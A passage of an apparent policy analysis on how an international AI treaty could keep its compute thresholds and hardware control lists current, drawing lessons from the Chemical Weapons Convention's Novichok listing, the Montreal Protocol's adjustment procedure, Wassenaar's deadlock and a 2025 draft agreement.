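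These projections are rough. The estimates come from tests of how well models predict text, in a period that included the invention of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones, so 16 H100s might gain less than the table shows. But even the slowest rate would cut a two-year project to four months.

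Faster chips are a reason to raise a threshold because they put more ordinary owners above it, and inspectors would waste most of their limited time on a list that covered every office computer. A training run of 10²⁴ operations is no more dangerous on faster chips. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a developer can build a more capable model with the same hardware. In the terms of the Stanford study of supercomputers, the speed that buyers can easily get is rising while the speed they need for dangerous work is falling.

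A treaty body can't keep lowering its limit for long to match improvements in algorithms. In the middle row of the table, a limit that did so would fall to about 11,200 TPP in three years, and three RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed it.

Whether to raise or lower the number also depends on its purpose. Belfield describes a threshold for government scrutiny of 10²⁶ operations, which is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few of the most advanced systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the amount of computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that the Act allows updates but contains no formula for them. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, want the European figure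 raised tenfold and reviewed regularly.

Those thresholds identify the leading developers. Scher and colleagues want to stop everyone from reaching a certain level of capability, so they set their ban slightly below the best models of 2025 as a buffer against better algorithms. They compare it with a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That cap could stay the same for decades because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, but developers keep getting more capability from 10²⁴ operations.

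Better hardware, such as a meter in each chip that counts the operations it actually performs, could eventually make peak speed less important. Ansari reports an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Lists that rely on datasheet speeds would therefore have to work for at least five and a half years, during which the top chip would become about nine times as fast if the trend in 16-bit speed continued.

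### The chemical schedules and the Novichok additions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors can visit. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have few uses except as weapons, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX.

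Governments have to ratify changes to the convention's articles, but not technical changes to its schedules. A member sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's agency. The agency's Executive Council of 41 governments then recommends that members accept or reject it. The recommendation becomes final if no member objects within 90 days. If one does, according to *CWC Treaty Article 15*, the yearly conference of all members decides at its next session. The conference looks for consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote, so a single government can delay a change but can't block it alone. An approved change takes effect for every member after 180 days.

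The schedules nevertheless stayed the same for 23 years (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. That summer a woman in a nearby town died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any part in the attack. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes the negotiations that followed, and OPCW documents supply some of the dates.

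| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two large families of Novichoks |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia made a rival proposal in five parts, two of which overlapped with the first proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommended the three countries' proposal by consensus |
| 25 February 2019 | The council declined to recommend Russia's proposal |
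| April 2019 | Russia objected to the three countries' proposal, which sent it to the conference |
| September 2019 | Russia dropped its fifth part, because the agency's staff had found that those chemicals did not meet the criteria |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopted both proposals by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes took effect |

The first date comes from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and the last from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The process took nearly 20 months, even though the council had agreed on the main proposal within three. At recent rates, the speed of the best AI chip would almost double in that time. National law can add to the delay. Canada had helped to propose the changes, but they came into force there on 5 February 2021, eight months later than for everyone else,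 according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).

The longest delay came before anyone proposed a change. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the original negotiations to avoid exposing their intelligence sources or drawing attention to a new class of poison. A former Soviet chemist published the structures about a decade before the Salisbury attack, but even then no government asked for a change. The same could happen with AI hardware, because a government that learns of a secret chip design from a spy may prefer to keep quiet about it.

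Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal, because the convention bans every toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose, a rule diplomats call the general-purpose criterion. Listing the chemicals added duties to declare the sites that make or hold them and to admit inspectors. Those duties did not apply to sites dismantled before June 2020. In April 2018, Russia had announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany, where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began. Costanzi and Koblentz noted that Russia would not have to declare the centre if it finished the demolition in time. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring owners to declare any newly listed equipment they held on the day the listing was proposed, even if they had since sold or destroyed it.

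The wording of the new entries also affects how soon they will need changing. Two of them cover large families of Novichoks, so a chemist can't evade them by altering a small part of the molecule. A third covers only one compound. Its close relatives remain outside the schedules, so Costanzi and Koblentz want the whole family added.

### The ozone treaty's adjustments

The *Montreal Protocol*, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further towards majority rule. Its members can make "adjustments" to how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and to the figures for how harmful each chemical is. Members must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting where they consider it. They must try to reach consensus, but if they can't, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote.

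The two-thirds majority originally had to include countries accounting for at least half of total consumption, which gave the largest industrial economies great influence. The London Amendment of 1990, whose text UNEP publishes, replaced that condition. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special terms and a majority of all other countries, so neither group can impose a change on the other.

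Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol are "binding on all Parties", according to the treaty text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. They take effect six months after the United Nations notifies governments, unless members choose another date. Some are very small. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the cap on HCFCs, which industry was using as temporary substitutes for more harmful chemicals. Members adopted this change on 7 December 1995, and it took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). An earlier set, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), also took effect about eight months after adoption.

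In practice, members have adopted their adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote still matters, because a government that objects alone knows the others could outvote it.

Members can use this procedure to adjust figures only for substances already in the annexes. To add a substance, they must amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only countries that ratify it. A United Nations notice records that they did both at one meeting in 1997. Under similar rules, an AI treaty body could vote to change the TPP figure for accelerators, but controlling network switches would require an amendment unless the original annex had included them. The drafters would have a strong reason to name every category at the start, even if they set some limits too high to cover any existing product.

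The ozone treaty's double majority could suit AI hardware, with countries that make chips and chipmaking tools in one group and importing countries in the other. This would partly address the complaint, made about nuclear suppliers, that they write rules for everyone else. But the United States and China might well refuse to join a treaty in which others could outvote them. Industrial countries accepted that risk for ozone partly because their companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, while Nvidia and Huawei have no comparable substitute for a fast chip.

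### Wassenaar's deadlock and the parallel national lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, and its members can't resort to a vote when they disagree. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 the group has struggled to agree on anything important. European officials have blamed Russia for blocking new entries to the control lists. Other governments also had good reason not to tell Russian officials which technologies worried them most. Removing Russia would also require consensus.

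Many of the other members responded by putting the same goods on their national lists. Spain did so in 2023 and Britain in April 2024, with controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, among other things. The United States followed that September. Several countries chose the same unusual limit for quantum computers, 34 qubits (the basic units of such a machine), which suggests they had agreed on it privately. The European Union added many of the goods to its common list in November 2025.

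The American rule gave other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls, because countries that do so can receive many of the goods without individual licences. This kept the lists fairly similar without a formal agreement, and Russia could not stop it.

The arrangement has drawbacks, though. An exporter has to check several national lists that may differ in small ways, and each government changes its own when it likes. Even a small difference can matter a lot. The American version of the lithography formula, for example, covers immersion machines, while Wassenaar's does not. Countries that took no part in the private talks also have less reason to adopt the result.

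Parallel lists worked here because most of the important suppliers already agreed. Such lists would work less well in a treaty whose two main members were the United States and China. If either blocked an update and the other acted alone, the result would be much like the export controls the two countries have now.

### The amendment powers in the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues assign most of the updating to the Coalition Technical Body, their agreement's technical staff. Under Article III, the body's Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions and inspection methods, and either the United States or China can veto them through the Executive Council.

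The draft isn't clear about what happens if the council does nothing. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that someone must approve them. Under Article XIV, it "may change specific definitions" subject to the veto, which suggests that a change stands unless a member rejects it. If changes need approval, the United States or China could stop an update by not answering; otherwise, it would have to object openly. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's answer.

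If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of a covered cluster, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The article does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue a change that has lapsed.

Thirty days is probably too short for an emergency change to the cluster limit. If the Director-General lowered the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible future limit, owners of ten or twelve H100s would have to move them to a declared site. When the agreement first takes effect, governments get 120 days to do this for larger clusters, and afterwards they update their registers only every 90 days. The emergency limit could begin and end before any of the newly covered clusters appeared in a register.

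The definitions of AI chips and of chipmaking equipment are not on the emergency list. If a company designed a processor that trained models well but fell outside the definition of an AI chip, the Director-General could lower the cluster limit at once but could not make the new processor count towards it. The definition's wording on hardware that buyers can "effectively" repurpose might cover the processor, though its maker would surely dispute that. Likewise, the Director-General could not quickly add a new kind of lithography tool, and even one shipment during the delay could matter for many years.

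A modest change to Article III would fix much of this. It could extend the emergency power to both definitions and let emergency revisions last 180 days, which is long enough for owners to comply and for the council to study the evidence. The two governments would give up some control, but either could still veto a revision when the 180 days end.

Article XIII of the draft also lets the technical body test models that developers train under supervision, to judge whether the limits still make sense. The tests can inform changes to the rules on training, research, clusters and the monitoring of chip use. The article does not mention the rules on chip production and trade. All members meet every three years to review how the agreement is working. Scher and colleagues say this interval may need to be shorter. They are right to doubt it, since the top chip's speed more than triples in that time.

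They also try to slow the changes that make updates necessary. Article VIII restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and research that makes training more efficient. If the restriction on chip design worked, there would be much less pressure to raise the thresholds. Progress in algorithms would be harder to stop, because a few people with ordinary computers can improve them, and Scher and colleagues expect some to continue. Most updates would then have to tighten the limits. If every tightening required both the United States and China to agree, the limits could gradually become too loose even if neither country cheated.

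Other members have no vote on any of this. They can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and an amendment takes effect once the council agrees. This is faster than ratification by every country, but the Netherlands or South Korea could be bound by changes it could not refuse to the rules on its most valuable exports.

### Fixed numbers

The simplest list sets a fixed numerical limit that applies until someone changes it. Exporters can plan around the limit, and a court can apply it without considering what the drafters intended. All the American chip limits work this way.

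Who benefits from a delay in updating the list depends on whether chips or algorithms are improving. As chips get faster, a fixed limit covers more products, so a government that wants strict controls can refuse to discuss raising it. This hurts manufacturers whose ordinary goods now exceed the limit. As algorithms improve, more dangerous work becomes possible below a fixed limit, so delay helps developers who want to avoid supervision. If changing the list requires consensus, one government can prolong either problem.

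Firms design products to fall just below fixed thresholds, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. If a treaty body were slow to update its list, firms would have years to sell each version. Removing an entry takes the same positive decision as adding one, so old entries tend to stay on the list after they stop serving a purpose.

### Thresholds tied to the best chip

A list could instead cover any chip that is at least a certain fraction as fast as the best one on sale. In 2022 the American limit of 4,800 TPP was about 30 per cent of the H100's score. If the limit had been set at 30 per cent of the best chip's score, it would have risen to 16,200 TPP when the B300 appeared in 2025.

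The H100, at 15,840 TPP, would then have dropped off the list, although it could still train the same models as before. Rubin Ultra would raise the limit to 120,000 TPP and take the B300 off the list too. Because a rival always gets older chips, this design suits a government that wants its companies to stay ahead, but not a treaty that aims to keep anyone from training a dangerous model. Every year it would release more powerful hardware while algorithms improve.

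Nobody gains much from delay, because the limit moves without a decision. But Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, could free its older products from controls by announcing a faster chip, perhaps one that it makes in very small numbers or that scores high in a format few customers use. To prevent this, the rule would have to count only chips sold in quantity and measure them all in one format, such as 16-bit arithmetic. Governments could also disagree about whether to count chips that a company builds for itself and never sells. Automatic removals would be hard to reverse, since a country could buy large numbers of the freed chips before anyone noticed a mistake.

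A formula could also lower the limit as algorithms improve. The technical body might train the same standard model every year, record how many operations it needed, and reduce the limits on training in proportion. It could then set those limits by measurement instead of arguing about danger. A formula for hardware would need a floor below which the limit could not fall, or the limit would soon cover gaming cards.

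### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Members can also keep a list current by giving every entry an end date. They then have to decide whether they still need each entry, and forgotten entries expire.

Expiry dates reverse who gains from delay. If an entry lapses after two years unless all members renew it, any government that wants the goods freed can withhold its consent, and it could dismantle the whole list this way. If the entry continues until members agree to remove it, a government can instead use its veto to keep outdated controls in place. The drafters must choose one of these defaults, but they can choose separately for each kind of good. Lithography tools stay useful for much longer than accelerators, so an accelerator entry could lapse too early without great damage, but an entry for tools should stay until members agree to remove it.

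The treaty could also set a fallback value to replace a numerical limit when it expires, much as the transistor allowance in the American foundry rule rises on set dates.

A review date without an expiry date is less drastic, but members can hold the review and change nothing. The Additional Protocol's unused amendment procedure suggests that they might. A treaty could require the technical body to publish a yearly proposal for each entry, with its reasons, and any government that objects to publish its reasons too.

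Companies can plan around a public timetable. A chipmaker could launch a redesigned product just after a review and sell it until the next one. Buyers could stockpile goods they expected members to list, as Chinese firms did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Yearly reviews would shorten the time a chipmaker could sell a redesigned product, and an emergency power to cover new products between reviews would reduce both problems. This design is the best of the four for removing items, because members must defend each entry or let it expire.

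### A broad clause with an illustrative list

The drafters could also put a general rule in the treaty's articles and use the list only for examples. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban based on purpose with schedules of chemicals subject to inspection, and the Zangger Committee calls the items on its list illustrative.

AI hardware has no single purpose, so a general rule for it would have to depend on capability. The rule might cover any processor that could feasibly train a model above the treaty's limit, alone or linked to others. A new type of chip that met this test would be controlled from its first day on sale, even if officials did not yet know about it.

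This removes most of the benefit of delay. It also makes redesign much less useful, since a company that cut its chip's link speed would still have to show that buyers could not train large models with the chip. The H800 would have failed that test. Companies would look for a lenient licensing office instead. The word "practically" leaves room for disagreement, and governments with large chip industries would be tempted to read it generously. The treaty would need a technical body that could give a binding answer within a few weeks, which the nuclear supplier groups have never offered exporters.

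Honest sellers would bear much of the cost because they could no longer rely on a datasheet. A small company that could not afford legal advice might stop exporting a harmless product.

Under a broad clause, deleting an example from the list would not free the item from control, because the clause would still cover it. Members would need a second list of exempt goods, such as phones and any processor below a stated speed. They could raise that speed as ordinary devices improved, without changing the clause. The Zangger Committee similarly exempts graphite and heavy water not meant for reactors.

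As the Novichok case shows, a broad clause can ban a weapon without making governments declare the laboratories that work with it. An AI treaty would likewise need exact entries for registration and inspection, because an inspector can't count the items in an open-ended category. Kelle warns, however, that lists can't fully put a general ban into practice, and he urged members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to reaffirm and clarify its general-purpose criterion.

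A treaty can combine the four designs in one annex. For accelerators, it could use a capability clause to cover new designs, and fixed numbers, reviewed yearly, so that exporters know which chips to register. Lithography tools change more slowly and have few buyers, so members could keep one fixed number for them with no expiry date and let the technical body add new types immediately.
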